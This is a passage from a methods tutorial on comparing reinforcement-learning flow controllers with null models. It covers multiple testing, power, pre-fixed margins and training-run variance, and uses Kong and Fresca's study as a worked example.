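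If the company instead claims that the controller beats at least one null model, a single false positive is enough to support the claim. If the controller were really equal to all four null models and the tests were independent, the chance of a false claim would be 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%. The company would need stricter tests for this claim, and also if it planned to report whichever comparisons came out well.

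In the cooling example, the lower ends of the four intervals are 9.4, 8.4, 1.4 and 0.4, all above zero, so we can claim that the policy beats every null model. Its leads over the random controller and the fixed schedule might both be less than 2 points, so we can't claim that it beats every null model by at least that much.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the company more likely to fail to establish a true claim. If each of four tests has 80% power and they are independent, the controller passes all four only 41% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because all four comparisons use the same scores for the learned controller. Even so, adding an irrelevant null model can only reduce the overall power, so each null model should correspond to part of the claim.

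### Freezing the references in a flow-control study

A developer who can change the null model after seeing the scores can usually find one that the policy beats. Kong and Fresca (2026) guarded against this in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, a study of controllers for simulated fluid flows. In one test, the controller spins three cylinders in a current to reduce a combination of drag and sideways force. The null policy applies no control and starts from the same flow state as the controller, so each result is a paired difference.

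Before scoring any controller in the final test, the researchers saved every no-control run and checked its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. They used three starting states to choose how strongly the controller should act and kept eight others for the final test. On those eight, a simple control rule reduced the combined force by 16.04%, and neural networks trained to stay close to this rule reduced it by 17.10% on average.

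Kong and Fresca also built a null model to test the main idea of the study, which is to audit a surrogate before using it. A surrogate is a learned approximation of the flow, and they train controllers on it because simulating the flow accurately takes a lot of computing. The audit checks whether the surrogate correctly predicts how a small change in the controller's action affects the result. For the null model, they built the same kind of control rule from a surrogate that had failed the audit, with the same flow states, fitting method and strength. This rule made the combined force 18.04% worse than no control.

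The comparison keeps everything except the credited ingredient, as advised, and the researchers wrote down the plan before fitting the rule. It isn't perfectly fair, because they had chosen the strength for the accepted surrogate's rule, and a weaker version of the rejected surrogate's rule might have done less harm. But the two results are 34 points apart, and measurements from the accurate simulator also showed that the rejected surrogate's rule pointed in a poor direction.

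A frozen reference still has to suit the claim being tested. In a test on turbulence, the controllers reduced the intensity of small-scale swirling by 82% compared with no control. They apply a constant push, plus a correction that depends on the state of the flow and can turn the push by at most five degrees. The comparison with no control shows that the whole action works, but the right null model for testing whether the correction helps is the constant push alone.

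Kong and Fresca also fixed a margin in advance for a non-inferiority test of their controller on a chaotic equation, where a lower cost is better. Their controller averaged a cost of 74.92 on eight new starting states, compared with 71.93 for a controller trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The difference was 2.99, with a 95% interval from −1.09 to 7.08. The margin was 10% of TD3's cost, or 7.19, so the new controller passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 8%, which shows why researchers shouldn't choose the margin after seeing the result.

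The test had two weaknesses. First, the researchers departed from their plan by changing one of the controller's settings from 0.90 to 0.999. They disclosed the change and used other starting states to choose the new value, so it shouldn't have biased the score. Second, they compared their controller with only one trained TD3 controller. The interval accounts for differences between starting states, but another TD3 training run might have produced a better or worse controller.

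The same study shows that a small number of training runs can hide a difference. For a single rotating cylinder, the simple rule reduced the combined force by 3.83%, while three controllers trained with PPO reduced it by 0.21% on average. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.10 to 13.35 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either method.

For the three-cylinder network and PPO, the reductions were 17.10% and 17.57%, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.10). Kong and Fresca say that seven training runs are too few to show that the methods perform equally. Whether seven are enough depends on how large a difference would matter. Their figures give a 90% interval of about −0.9 to 0 points for the difference. If Kong and Fresca had decided in advance that a difference of 1 point didn't matter, the methods would have passed an equivalence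 test, but with a margin of half a point the methods would have failed.

A narrow interval can also come from repeating the wrong part of the experiment. The 3.83% reduction for the single cylinder has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points across starting states. But when the researchers repeated the whole rule-building process three times, the timing of the rotations varied enough to change the result by an estimated 0.8 to 1.0 points. Testing more starting states would give a more precise score for one rule, but it wouldn't show how good a rule the method usually produces.

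### What to report

- The exact claim, and the ingredient it credits for the gain.
- What each null model keeps and removes, and when the developer fixed it.
- The number of candidates tried and the budget spent, for the policy and for each null model.
- The raw scores of the policy, every null model and the strong baseline on the same test cases.
- The paired differences with confidence intervals, and whether the repetitions are test cases, training runs or both.
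- The smallest worthwhile gain, the reason for it, and the power of the test to detect it.
- Any departures from the plan, and every comparison that the policy failed.
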